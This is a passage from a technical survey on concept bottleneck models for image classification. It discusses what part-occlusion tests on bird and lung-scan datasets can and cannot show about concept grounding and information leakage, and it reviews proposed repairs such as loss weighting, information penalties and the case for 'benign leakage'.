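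The breakdown by part explains this pattern. When the concept described the head, blurring its part lowered the local-patch model's score by 0.755, and the predicted species changed in 49.4% of pairs. For all other parts the drop was 0.135 and the species changed in 13.9% of pairs. The average of 0.437 describes neither group. It lies roughly midway between them because head concepts have a weight of a little under half:

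0.49 × 0.755 + 0.51 × 0.135 = 0.44.

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the model responds to local evidence, but that this evidence often comes from the head even when the concept describes another part. This agrees with their keypoint test, in which wing and tail scores seldom peaked near the wing or tail.

A random control mask does not expose such a failure. In the raven example, hiding each concept's own part causes an average drop of 0.4 in the model that uses the bill for both concepts. A random patch that misses the bill causes no drop, so the contrast with a random mask is 0.4 and the model appears well grounded. Hiding the unrelated part also causes an average drop of 0.4, so the contrast with an unrelated part is 0. The local-patch model's contrasts of 0.355 and 0.153 fall between this extreme and that of a model that always uses the right part.

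Subtracting the average effect of a random mask from the drop for non-head parts leaves 0.135 − 0.082 = 0.053, which gives a rough idea of how weak the response was. The same subtraction for the head leaves 0.755 − 0.082 = 0.673. Both figures assume that random masks affect the two groups equally, and we cannot check this from the published averages. For wing or tail concepts, subtracting the effect of masking an unrelated part instead could even give a negative result, if the unrelated part was often the head.

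An average can also obscure a strong response for a single part. The CEM's average drop of 0.034 could reflect a weak response for every part, but it could equally come from a drop of 0.58 for one of the 17 groups and none for the other 16. Someone deciding whether to trust the model's beak concepts would need the figure for the beak.

### Why raw drops are not comparable between models

Saralajew and colleagues warn against directly comparing the local-patch model's drop in the audit with the CEM's, partly because the scores have different scales. The local-patch model outputs a similarity between −1 and 1, and the CEM outputs a probability between 0 and 1. The raw drops are 0.437 for the local-patch model and 0.034 for the CEM, a ratio of about 13. As shares of the possible range, the drops are 22% and 3.4%, a ratio of about 6.

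A third scale gives another result, and none of the three is obviously the right one. During training, the sigmoid function converts the local-patch model's similarity into a probability. For similarities between −1 and 1, its slope is between 0.20 and 0.25, so a drop of 0.437 in similarity is a drop of about 0.09 to 0.11 in probability. That is only about three times the CEM's drop. For parts other than the head, the local-patch model's drop would be about 0.03, the same as the CEM's average.

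Even when two models use the same scale, the drop in probability depends on how confident each model was before the part was hidden. Suppose that hiding a part lowers a model's raw score, or logit, by 3. If the logit was 1, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.12, a drop of 0.61. If the logit was 6, the probability falls from 0.998 to 0.953, a drop of 0.045. A very confident model can therefore have a small drop in probability even though it has lost as much evidence as a less confident one.

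The images and the choice of concepts also differ. Saralajew and colleagues cropped the photographs to the bird for the local-patch model but not for the CEM, so a mask of a given size would cover less of the bird in the cropped images. They also used more than twice as many image–concept pairs for the local-patch model, and the additional pairs may have been easier or harder.

Raman and colleagues found a change of 0.035 for a CEM on CUB, and Saralajew and colleagues found a drop of 0.034, but these figures measure different things. The first is the average absolute change under black masks and, by its formula, covers all concepts. The second is the average fall under blur for concepts that were present. The match is therefore a coincidence. The more meaningful agreement is that in both studies, hiding an unrelated part had almost the same effect as hiding the right one.

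Dividing the effect of hiding the right part by the effect of hiding an unrelated one removes the units, but confidence still affects the ratio when changes are large. On CUB, the ratio is 1.5 for the local-patch model and 1.1 for the CEM in the audit, and between 1.0 and 1.1 for all four models of Raman and colleagues except the probabilistic CBM. The probabilistic CBM's ratio is also about 1.1 (0.008 to 0.007), but these values are so small that a rounding error of 0.0005 in each could shift the ratio to anywhere between 1.0 and 1.3.

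## What an occlusion result does and does not show about leakage

In most of the experiments in the previous section, hiding a part of the object barely changed the score of the concept that describes it. Raman and colleagues and Saralajew and colleagues conclude that concept scores often do not respond to the right part of the image. To conclude that the scores also contain leaked information, one needs a longer argument with five premises:

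1. The annotated part contains all the legitimate evidence for the concept.
2. The mask removes that evidence and nothing else.
3. The model can process the masked image as it would an ordinary one.
4. A grounded score must fall when its evidence disappears.
5. A score that does not fall contains leaked information.

Researchers can make the first three roughly true by choosing concepts and masks carefully. The fourth often fails when parts are correlated, and the fifth is false as a general rule.

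### Evidence outside the annotated part

Some concepts, such as a bird's size, have no particular location. Occlusion tests on CUB usually leave these concepts out, so the results do not apply to them.

Concepts that compare two parts are easier to overlook. One CUB concept is "bill shorter than head", which nobody can judge from the bill alone. But the mapping that Saralajew and colleagues use assigns every bill concept to the beak. If a researcher hides the crown as an "unrelated" part and the score changes, the change counts against the model, even though the concept depends on the head.

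Medical imaging has similar concepts. *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) describes a CBM that judges from CT scans whether a lung nodule is malignant. One of its six concepts is subtlety, a rating of how hard the nodule is to notice, which depends on the surrounding tissue as well as on the nodule.

The best approach is to test only concepts with a clear location, such as wing colour, and to assign the others to every part they involve. It is then reasonable to assume that the visual evidence for a concept lies in its assigned parts, but a good result for wing colour provides little evidence about the concepts left out.

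### What the mask removes

A patch around a CUB keypoint may leave enough of the wing visible to keep the score high if it is too small, or lower the score by also covering the belly if it is too large. Varying the patch size helps tell these cases apart, because if a model uses the wing, its score should fall mostly while the patch is spreading over the wing.

Overlapping parts cause a problem at any patch size. Saralajew and colleagues map "under tail" concepts to the tail and the belly, and "upper tail" concepts to the tail and the back. A mask for under tail concepts also hides the evidence for belly concepts, so the belly cannot serve as an unrelated part when testing under tail concepts.

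In the lung model, the concepts overlap almost completely in the image, because concepts such as spiculation (spikes at the edge), lobulation and texture all describe the same nodule. Hiding the nodule can show whether the model uses it, but not whether the spiculation score depends on the spikes or on the texture.

A mask can also add information, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes. If researchers black out the box around each object in a kitchen scene, a long, thin black box suggests a spoon. The "spoon" score might then stay high because of the mask itself.

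Parveen and Zia's model shows how much work it takes to exclude part of an image completely. The model divides each scan into 64 patches, and a gate closes some of them. The researchers kept the pattern of open and closed patches fixed and replaced the closed patches with strong noise or air. The concept scores did not change at all in any of 15 trained models.

However, the guarantee holds only while the pattern is fixed, and the pattern depends on the image. In an earlier version of the model, the researchers replaced the closed patches with air and let the model recompute the gate. All the closed patches opened, and the raw concept scores changed by 0.445 on average. Hiding part of an image can therefore change which parts the model uses, as well as remove the hidden content.

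### How image classifiers respond to masks

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied how masking affects ordinary image classifiers. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of photographs and recorded how ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, classified the results. When they blacked out a random half of each photograph, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, apparently because the network was responding to the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least relevant patches first.

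The distortion can favour a particular answer. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they masked irrelevant regions, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. If "tumour" were a concept in a CBM, its score would drop under almost any mask, and a researcher who used no control masks might interpret the drop as a sign of grounding.

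This bias is more likely to make an occlusion result look falsely good than falsely bad. An unfamiliar mask usually changes the score itself, so a poorly grounded score can appear to respond to the missing part. If a score stays at 0.9, evidently neither the mask nor the missing part had much effect, unless the mask raised the score by about as much as the missing part lowered it. Control masks can also reveal this cancellation. If a random patch raises the score by 0.2 and hiding the wing leaves it unchanged, the loss of the wing probably lowered it by about 0.2.

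### Ways to reduce masking artefacts

Vision transformers allow cleaner removal because they process an image as a set of separate patches. Jain and colleagues left out the patches they wanted to remove, and the transformer usually kept its original prediction, even with large parts of the image missing. This method does not work for convolutional networks, which need a complete image.

When Jain and colleagues blacked out a random half of the patches during training, a convolutional network's predictions changed much less often under masks. But a CBM retrained this way is a different model from the one under test. Training with masks also encourages a model to infer hidden parts from visible ones, which keeps concept scores high when a part is missing.

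In another form of retraining, researchers remove the same regions from the training and test images and train a new classifier on what is left. Parveen and Zia removed 16 of the 64 patches from each scan and measured how well new classifiers ranked nodules by malignancy (AUC):

| Patches removed | Nodule in the centre | Nodule moved off centre |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| Random patches | 0.827 | 0.823 |
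| Patches that the gate ranks highest | 0.721 | 0.666 |
| The central block | 0.647 | 0.886 |

Removing the central block hurt the classifier most when the block contained the nodule. When the nodule had moved, removing the same block improved the classifier, probably because it left less irrelevant detail to overfit. These results show where a new classifier can find information about malignancy, but not which patches the original CBM used for a concept.

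Inpainting replaces the hidden area with realistic software-generated content. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says there is no agreed best way to erase information from an image, and calls inpainting and blurring good candidates. Inpainting works well for removing an object from a background, but it is risky for removing part of a bird. If a red wing is hidden, the software may well paint it back based on the rest of the bird, and the "red wing" score would then probably stay high.

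Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper correction that leaves the model unchanged. They adjust its raw outputs z with a linear formula,

R(z) = Wz + b,

and choose W and b so that the adjusted outputs for masked inputs match the model's predictions for the originals. On brain scans, this produced better rankings of the important regions. Applying it to concept scores would require care, because the fitting procedure treats every change under a mask as an error. If the masks used for fitting often cover the wings, the correction will also remove some of the fall that the researcher wants to measure.

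### Text and tables

Masking causes similar problems in other kinds of data. Sridhar and colleagues replaced words in medical exam questions with a placeholder, and values in patient records with averages. Their correction reduced the resulting bias in both cases.

Part occlusion is also harder to define for text and tabular data. A concept such as "athletic performance" may depend on a whole article, with no annotated part to hide, even though deleting words is easy. In a table, the evidence for a concept may be a single column, but there is no neutral value to put in its place. If a researcher replaces a patient's high blood pressure with the average, the model receives evidence of normal blood pressure instead of no evidence. Raman and colleagues leave tests on tabular data to future work.

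### Correlated parts

Even a perfect mask leaves the rest of the object in view, and the rest may reveal what the mask hides. Suppose 95% of birds with a certain head also have red wings, compared with 30% of all birds (these figures are invented). If a photograph shows the head but not the wings, the best estimate of the probability that the bird has red wings is 0.95, and a model that lowered its score to 0.5 would be less accurate.

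One model might use the wings when they are visible and the head otherwise, while another might always use the head.

| What the photograph shows | "Red wings" score of A | "Red wings" score of B |
|---|---|---|
| The head and red wings | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| The head, with the wings hidden | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Red wings, with the head hidden | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| The head and brown wings | 0.01 | 0.95 |

Hiding the red wings lowers model A's score by 0.04 and leaves model B's unchanged. Model A uses the right evidence whenever that evidence is available, yet its drop is close to the average of 0.034 that Saralajew and colleagues found for a CEM. A small drop therefore cannot show that a model ignores the part.

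Hiding the head separates the two models much better, because A's score stays the same and B's falls by 0.65. A researcher who suspects a proxy should therefore hide the proxy and leave the concept's own part visible. Photographs in which the proxy and the concept disagree, such as one of a bird with this head and brown wings, also help distinguish the models.

Heidemann and colleagues tested concept predictors whose training data contained no such disagreements. They made 15 datasets of computer-generated scenes, and in each dataset two of the six shapes always appeared together or not at all. When they tested the predictors on scenes where the shapes varied independently, accuracy fell for at least one of the paired shapes in every dataset. For example, after training with the torus and the icosphere together, a predictor's accuracy was 99.5% for the torus and 43.1% for the icosphere. It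 had behaved like model B, and no scene in its training data could have revealed the mistake.

Correlated parts are common in real data. Heidemann and colleagues count 119 pairs of CUB concepts with a correlation of at least 0.6. Many of the strongest correlations involve the same colour on neighbouring parts, such as a yellow breast and a yellow belly. On German traffic signs, an octagonal shape always appears with the word "stop", so the word can be inferred from the shape even when the word is covered.

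### What the labels teach a model to do

Class-level labels directly reward high scores for hidden parts, because a tail that is out of view keeps its species' usual label. If that label is "present", a score of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the cross-entropy loss and a score of 0.5 adds 0.69. Training therefore penalises a model for becoming less certain when the tail is hidden, while researchers who run occlusion tests count it as a fault if the model stays certain.

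The correct score for a concept when its part is hidden depends on what the concept means. If "red wings" means that the bird has red wings, a high score can be correct even when the wings are hidden. If it means that the photograph shows red wings, the score should fall close to 0. CUB's class-level labels fit the first meaning, but users who check a score against the photograph may assume the second.

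Raman and colleagues expect that hiding the tail would lower confidence towards 50%. This is right only if the rest of the bird gives no clue about the tail and half of all birds have the tail in question. If a concept is absent, its score may even have to rise when the part is hidden. In the example, hiding the brown wings should raise model A's score from 0.01 to 0.95. Saralajew and colleagues test only concepts that are present, so they could not observe such a rise, or cases where a model detects a concept that the bird does not have.

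Raman and colleagues accept that correlated evidence can make concept predictions more accurate, but argue that a score should reflect the presence of the concept and not a correlation. Otherwise the score no longer explains the label, and the model becomes less robust to irrelevant changes in the image. A linear label predictor may also count the same evidence twice, because evidence from the head then contributes through both the wing score and the head scores.

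This is a good reason to want scores that depend only on the relevant part, but it does not justify the premise. A score can stay high because the model has correctly inferred the hidden part, so an unchanged score does not prove that the model ignores that part when it is visible.

The defence does not work when the parts are independent, as the shapes are in Raman and colleagues' artificial images. The CEM responded similarly to right and wrong masks on those images, which is therefore stronger evidence of a fault than the same result on birds.

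### A model that passes masking but fails an adversarial test

A good occlusion result does not show that a model's concept scores depend only on the right part of the image. On the same artificial images, the seven-layer CBM responded to masks almost ideally (0.500 for the right shape and 0.052 for a wrong one), but the adversarial search outside the right shape moved its scores by 1.000, the whole range. The CEM did much worse than the CBM under masks but somewhat better under the search.

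Blacking out a wrong shape is one of the changes the search can choose, so a complete search always finds an effect at least as large as the mask's. A large change in the score under an irrelevant mask therefore proves that outside pixels affect the score, but they may still affect it when the change is small.

The two results can differ because the effects of many pixels may cancel out. Suppose that 1,000 outside pixels have a brightness of 0.5, and that half have a weight of +0.01 in the raw score and the other half have a weight of −0.01. Blacking them all out leaves the raw score unchanged. Raising the first half to 1 and lowering the second half to 0 adds 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 5 to the raw score, which raises a probability of 0.05 to 0.89.

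The adversarial result does not show that this CBM leaks, since the altered images may never occur in practice. The masking result does not rule out leakage, because researchers judge occlusion by how much a score changes, and a small change can carry as much information as a large one. For example, if a score is always 0.93 next to a triangle and 0.98 next to a square, the neighbouring shape can be identified perfectly from the score, even though the two values differ by only 0.05.

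### Four combinations of locality and leakage

Leakage scores depend only on ordinary images, so a developer could make a model pass an occlusion test, which uses masked images, without changing its leakage scores. For example, the developer could add a component that detects blurred wings and sets the wing score to 0. The model would then pass the test, but its scores on ordinary images would stay the same.

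The crows and ravens of the four-species example show that all four combinations are possible for the "black wings" score:

| | No surplus information | Surplus information |
|---|---|---|
| **Score falls when the wings are hidden** | Exactly 1 for both species, based on the colour of the wings | 0.8 for crows and 0.9 for ravens, based on the gloss of the wings |
| **Score stays the same when the wings are hidden** | Exactly 1 for both species, based on the heavy black bill | 0.8 for crows and 0.9 for ravens, based on the shape of the bill |

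The score based on gloss leaks but still passes the occlusion test. The exact score based on the bill fails the test, but it adds no task information as long as all photographs of a species have the same concept label.

Parveen and Zia's experiments also show that controlling which patches their lung model could use did not determine how much its concepts revealed about each other. They compared two versions of the model, both with the gate that excludes closed patches. One version gave each concept its own section of the internal representation, and in the other, all concepts shared the whole representation. The researchers measured how well the features for one concept predicted the other concepts, beyond what correlations between the true concepts would explain. This excess was 0.024 lower (in AUC) with separate sections.

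In the study by Heidemann and colleagues, the photograph without a bill gives good evidence of a proxy, but they trained no label predictor, so the result cannot show that any extra information reached a label.

The best defence of the fifth premise is that proxies and species information often occur together, even if neither implies the other. Using class-level labels, Saralajew and colleagues varied how much of a photograph each feature could cover and measured how well a linear probe could identify the species from the concept scores.

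| Area available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores came from outside a small patch. However, not all of this information is leakage. Small patches also exclude legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing, and concept accuracy fell along with species accuracy. The true class-level concepts already identify every species, so even the 72% does not exceed that baseline. A failed occlusion test is therefore a reason to measure leakage, but it does not measure leakage itself.

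### When the label changes but the score does not

In the audit by Saralajew and colleagues, blurring a concept's part often changed the species the CEM predicted, while that concept's score hardly moved. This does not show that the label depends on a bypass, because the audit reports only the score of the concept whose part was blurred. The model has 111 other concepts, and the label may have changed because their scores did.

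A small change in a concept score can also change the predicted label. Suppose two species have sums of 4.50 and 4.49, and a concept has a weight of 0 for the first and 3 for the second. If the concept score rises by 0.01, the second sum becomes 4.52 and the label changes.

The conclusion is much stronger if the label changes while every displayed score stays exactly the same. A label predictor that receives only those scores would have to give the same label, so the change proves that it receives other information. This could happen with the energy-based model in *Measuring What Matters*, because it predicts the label from the image.

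Masking a part usually changes the displayed scores at least slightly, but researchers can hold them fixed. In a CEM, they could recompute the label using the vectors from the masked image and all the displayed probabilities from the original. Any change in the label would then have to come from the vectors.

Such a change would prove that a bypass exists, but not that it carries useful information about the species, because the mask might have distorted the vectors in a way that never happens on ordinary photographs. The bypass gap measures how much accuracy on ordinary photographs the displayed scores cannot explain. For the CEM, finding both such a change and a bypass gap would be good evidence of leakage through the vectors.

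### What part occlusion can establish

With suitable masks and controls, part occlusion can detect:

- a concept score that responds to an unrelated part about as much as to its own;
- a score that stays high without its part, although nothing else in the image gives a clue to the concept;
- a bypass, if the label changes while all the displayed scores are held fixed.

It can suggest, but not prove:

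- proxy evidence, if a score stays high and the hidden part is correlated with visible ones;
- surplus information, if the suspected proxy also distinguishes between labels that share the same concept value;
- grounding, if hiding the right part has a much larger effect than hiding any other part.

It cannot detect:

- surplus information that comes from the correct part, such as the gloss of a wing;
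- the difference between two concepts that describe the same region;
- faults in concepts that have no location;
- the amount of leakage, in bits or in percentage points of accuracy.

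## From detecting leakage to correcting it

Suppose a developer blurs the tail in a set of photographs and the "black tail" score stays at 0.9. The failed test identifies one concept and one part of the bird, but it doesn't show what other evidence the model uses, how much that evidence adds about the species, or whether the label predictor depends on it. The right repair depends on the answers. If the score depends on the head, the concept predictor needs different training data or a narrower view of the image. If small differences in the score distinguish species, the developer has to make the scores coarser or penalise the extra information. If the label comes from a hidden vector, retraining the tail concept may not change the label.

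### Separating correlated concepts

Heidemann and colleagues tried two repairs for concepts that act as proxies for each other, both on computer-generated scenes. One was to train a separate network for each shape. When cubes and tori always appeared together, a shared network recognised cubes with only 44.0% accuracy and cylinders with only 77.2%, even though cylinders varied independently. They suspect that the network never learned features of cubes that would also have helped with cylinders. With separate networks, accuracy rose to 98.3% for cylinders but stayed at 44.1% for cubes. The method therefore helps concepts outside the correlated pair but not the pair itself, and on CUB it would take 112 networks.

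The other repair gives more weight in the training loss to scenes that contain only one of the two correlated shapes. The table shows accuracy on test scenes in which the shapes vary independently.

| Shape | Correlated with | Correlation | Unweighted | Weighted | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icosphere | torus | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% | 12 |
| Cube | cone | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 12 |
| Icosphere | torus | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% | 14 |
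| Cube | cone | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% | 18 |

The small number of scenes that contain only one of the two shapes helps explain why the gains are limited. If each shape appears in half of the scenes and the correlation is ρ, these scenes make up a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of the dataset. For ρ = 0.94 that is 3%, or about 300 scenes out of 10,000. Giving each of them a weight of 14 raises their share of the total weight to 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.97) = 30%, the same share as in an unweighted dataset with a correlation of 0.4. Accuracy was still lower than for models trained on uncorrelated scenes, probably because weighting repeats the same 300 scenes instead of adding new ones. At a correlation of 1, no scenes contain only one of the two shapes, so there are none to weight.

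Correcting leakage would be harder with birds, because CUB has many correlated pairs of concepts, while each of these synthetic datasets had one. A photograph that separates one pair may reinforce the correlation in another. CUB's labels are also assigned by class, so even if weighting emphasises species that have a yellow breast but no yellow belly, a model can still recognise those species by their heads and infer the labels.

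### Changing the data

More varied data may also weaken proxies, since Raman and colleagues got more consistent concept scores with it. Heidemann and colleagues suggest generating images in which the concepts are independent, or marking a concept's location in a few images. Ramachandram's part-based model, which improved with very few keypoints, supports marking locations.

On CUB, a developer can also train on image-level labels. This made the local-patch model of Saralajew and colleagues rely less on the head, but it also reduced accuracy. Measured against the labels it was trained on, the model's concept accuracy was 74.8%, compared with 90.4% for class-level labels. A probe on its scores predicted the species with 25% accuracy instead of 43%. Some of the loss in concept accuracy must come from crowdworkers' errors, which a model cannot predict. To limit the influence of these errors,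 the researchers gave a label full weight only if the worker was certain, and a weight of 0.1 if the worker marked the part as not observable.

Image-level labels may also shift the problem from the concept scores to the hidden vectors. The CEM's bypass gap was about twice as large with image-level labels as with class-level labels. A developer who checked only the concept scores could see better grounding and miss that the predicted labels had come to depend more on the hidden vectors.

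### Limiting what each score can use

Another way to exclude proxy evidence is to keep distant pixels out of the concept score. Saralajew and colleagues did this by shrinking the image area available to each feature. Going from most of the image to patches of 33 by 33 pixels lowered a probe's species accuracy by about 5 points for each point of concept accuracy lost. Shrinking the patches further lowered it by only about 2 points for each point lost, because very small patches miss shapes, patterns and colours that span several parts. The researchers therefore settled on 33 pixels, but they caution that changing the network may have altered more than the patch size.

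Small patches limit how much of the image a score can depend on, but not which part. The keypoint test showed that a tail score can still come from a patch on the head.

The same experiments tested separate output heads, which give each concept its own feature vector on top of a shared network. With ResNet-50, separate heads raised concept accuracy from 82.5% to 95.8%, but they also raised the probe's species accuracy from 65% to 72%. Separating the concepts made the concept scores more accurate without removing species information from them. This result may not apply to ordinary CBMs, because the experiment scored each concept by the angle between the feature vector and the concept's vector. A single shared feature vector can point towards two concepts at once only if the two concepts' vectors are nearly the same.

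Jeon and colleagues leave the network's view of the image unrestricted and use a training penalty to guide it. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP rates how well each patch of the image matches each concept.
2. With the help of these ratings, the model learns a typical feature vector for each concept, and maps where in the image that vector fits.
3. A penalty pulls the map of what influences the concept score towards the map of where the concept fits.

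The penalty did not reduce label accuracy much. On CUB, the model identified 75.2% of the birds, compared with 73.2% for LF-CBM and 76.5% for VLG-CBM. The improvement in its saliency maps is less clear. The highlighted area covered 51% of a part's box, compared with 38% for LF-CBM. But the overlap as a share of the combined area rose only from 28% to 30%, so the model's maps must also have highlighted more of the surroundings. The gain was more convincing on cars, where the overlap as a share of the combined area rose from 18% to 30%.

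Better localisation does not rule out surplus information. Jeon and colleagues' training objective combines the label loss, the localisation penalty and an auxiliary classifier's loss, with no separate term for concept labels. The label loss acts directly on the concept scores, as in joint training, so the scores could still encode the species.

General-purpose methods for making networks more robust have done worse. Neither weight decay, which penalises large weights, nor the adversarial training mentioned earlier brought Raman and colleagues' adversarial locality score below 0.6 without reducing accuracy. These models had already reached perfect accuracy on images of independent shapes, so the ordinary training loss did not push them to ignore the other shapes.

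### Hard and autoregressive scores

In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed hard concept scores as a remedy for surplus information, together with an autoregressive concept predictor. This model predicts the concepts one at a time, taking earlier values into account, which helps it avoid combinations that no bird has.

Almudévar and colleagues found no consistent reduction in outside information in the internal representations of autoregressive models. On MPI3D, a set of images of objects on a robot arm, the representation reduced uncertainty about the omitted factor by 28.2%, compared with 28.1% for an ordinary CBM. But label accuracy fell from 99.9% to 24.2%. The autoregressive model rounds its concepts after computing the representation, so the extra information stayed inside the model but no longer reached the label predictor. Someone who measured only the representation would wrongly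 conclude that the repair had failed.

### Penalising extra information

Almudévar and colleagues propose a penalty on everything in a score that the true concept value does not explain. For a yes-or-no concept with raw score z, it comes to

(z − t)² / 2,

where the target t is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. During training, the model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score.

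In the four-species example, the graded "black wings" scores of 0.8 for crows and 0.9 for ravens correspond to raw scores of 1.39 and 2.20. The penalties are 1.30 and 0.32, and both disappear only if each species has a raw score of exactly 3. The ordinary concept loss allows the model to encode information in tiny differences, such as between 2.99 and 3.01, but the noise would drown these out. To keep the two species reliably apart, the model would need raw scores such as 1 and 5, each with a penalty of 2.

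The table shows the effect of three penalty strengths. "Outside information" is the reduction in uncertainty described earlier, averaged over the omitted factors relevant to the label. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset | Quantity | Ordinary CBM | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | Outside information | 28.1% | 10.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
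| | Label accuracy | 99.9% | 92.7% | 46.0% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | Outside information | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| | Label accuracy | 100% | 100% | 32.2% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Outside information | 18.5% | 18.0% | 18.1% | 17.6% |
| | Label accuracy | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | Outside information | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| | Label accuracy | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |

On the two artificial datasets, the strong penalty removed all the measured outside information, but the model also lost most of its label accuracy. On photographs, the penalty removed much less. The reduction on CUB is not much larger than the variation between runs, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on varied images. Concept accuracy fell only slightly, from 96.3% to 95.8% on CUB. They therefore argue that the lower label accuracy is not a defect, since it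 shows that the model relies less on information from outside the concepts.

The weak penalty on Shapes3D shows how a leakage measurement can overstate a repair. The penalty removed most of the measured information, but label accuracy stayed at 100%, about 70 points higher than under the strong penalty. The measurement covers only the colours of the floor and wall, while the label is the shape of the object. The label predictor must still have received enough information about the shape to identify it.

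In practice, a developer does not know which factors the concept list omits and cannot measure them in this way. Almudévar and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty strength using the oracle impurity score, which needs only the concept labels. Its rank correlation with the outside information ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 across five datasets. These correlations are across different models on the same data, so they offer some support for using the score to rank versions of a model, but not for using it to measure the amount of leakage.

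Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a related penalty but report higher label accuracy instead of lower. One version of their training objective is, apart from constants,

label loss + concept loss + β × I(X; Ĉ),

so it penalises all the information that the scores contain about the image, including information about the concepts themselves. On CUB, this version raised the species accuracy of a jointly trained CBM with soft scores from 70.8% to 72.6%, and cut its oracle impurity score by more than half. For independently trained models with hard scores, the impurity score fell by less than the variation between runs.

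The two results are easier to reconcile if one applies the formula to the four species, with all losses in bits and β at 0.5, the value that Galliamov and colleagues used:

| "Black wings" score | Label loss | Concept loss | 0.5 × information about the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0 | 0.24 | 1 | 1.24 |
| Exact | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The graded score has the lower total, so the penalty is too weak to remove the leak. A surplus bit about the species reduces the label loss by 1 and adds only 0.5 to the penalty. At this strength, details that do not help with the label raise the total loss, but task leakage still lowers it. Real training is less tidy, but the calculation is consistent with a rise in species accuracy. The impurity score could fall at the same time, because it covers only information about other concepts.

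Other results also leave the penalty's effect uncertain. Galliamov and colleagues tried six values of β without a conclusive result. They also found that ordinary CBMs sometimes retained less information about the image than the penalised versions, although the penalty is meant to reduce that information. They attribute this to ordinary CBMs discarding useful information as well as noise. Measuring concepts-task leakage before and after adding the penalty would show more directly whether the scores contain less surplus information about the species.

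### Training against the test

A developer might try to repair an occlusion failure by adding masked photographs to the training set, for example by blurring the wings and training the model to give "black wings" a score of 0.5. The model might then learn to use the wings, but it could also learn to recognise the blur and lower the score whenever the wings are blurred. In that case, the score on ordinary photographs would still come from the bill. This risk follows from how training works and is not an experimental finding.

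Control masks might not reveal this shortcut, because a model can learn to distinguish a blur over the wings from a blur over the legs. A fill not used in training, such as black instead of blur, would be a better check. Photographs in which the wings are naturally out of view would be better still, and CUB's keypoints record which parts are visible. The developer could also change only the bill. If the "black wings" score still changes with the bill, the repair has taught the model to respond to masks rather than to rely on the wings.

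The same caution applies to penalties. If a model is trained to reduce a leakage score, a lower score is weak evidence that leakage has fallen, because the model may have moved the information somewhere the score does not measure. A second measurement not used in training is more informative.

### The case for keeping some leakage

A developer can easily remove a bypass by disconnecting the hidden vectors and passing only the concept scores to the label predictor, but the model then loses accuracy. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should often keep such a route and control it. He reasons that concept lists are usually incomplete, so an accurate model needs task information from outside them. He also cites user studies as evidence that people are unwilling to give up accuracy for interpretability. He calls the outside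 information "benign leakage" if it does not interfere with corrections.

His definition divides each concept's representation into a part C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, and a residual Rᵢ, which it leaves alone. Benign leakage has to meet two conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). Together, the residuals supply all the label information that the true concepts lack.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all the other concepts. The correctable part adds as much to the rest of the model as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

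Suppose the four-species model has an exact "black wings" score and a residual that records only whether the tail is long. Together they identify the species, and each contributes 1 bit. If a user corrects the wings of a long-tailed bird from "not black" to "black", the label correctly changes from cardinal to raven, so this leakage is benign. If the residual identifies the species by itself, sufficiency still holds, but the wing score adds 0 bits instead of 1. The label predictor can then work without the wing score, and correcting that score may have no effect.

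To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss equal to the label loss after all concept scores have been replaced by their true values. He proves that minimising this term gives sufficiency, provided that corrections leave the residual intact and the label predictor is flexible enough. Minimising the term does not guarantee localization, because a residual that identifies the species would also bring it to zero. He hypothesises that localization will still occur because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the true concept values that the term supplies should be simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

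The main evidence comes from the hybrid bird model described earlier, with its 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers. Trained in the usual way, it barely responded to corrections. With the added term, its accuracy rose as the researcher supplied true concepts, and it ended above that of an independently trained CBM that had received all 22. The two models' label predictors also weighted the concepts similarly, sharing an average of 4.31 of their five largest weights for each species, compared with 4.45 for two independently trained CBMs and 2.01 for a hybrid model without the added term.

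In another experiment, Espinosa Zarlenga applied the term to 22 units of an ordinary network that had no concept loss. The network began to respond to corrections, and the units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81. This supports the simplicity hypothesis, although 0.81 is well below the hybrid model's 0.94.

These results refute the claim that leakage always prevents useful corrections. They are weaker evidence that the model remains interpretable. The overlap in the five largest weights does not show how much the 500 unnamed numbers contribute in total, since many small weights can outweigh five large ones. The experiments also use class-level labels, so a "correction" gives the value typical of the species, even when the relevant part is out of view. Better accuracy after such corrections shows that the label predictor uses the concept values, but it does not show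 that the concept scores come from the right part of the photograph.

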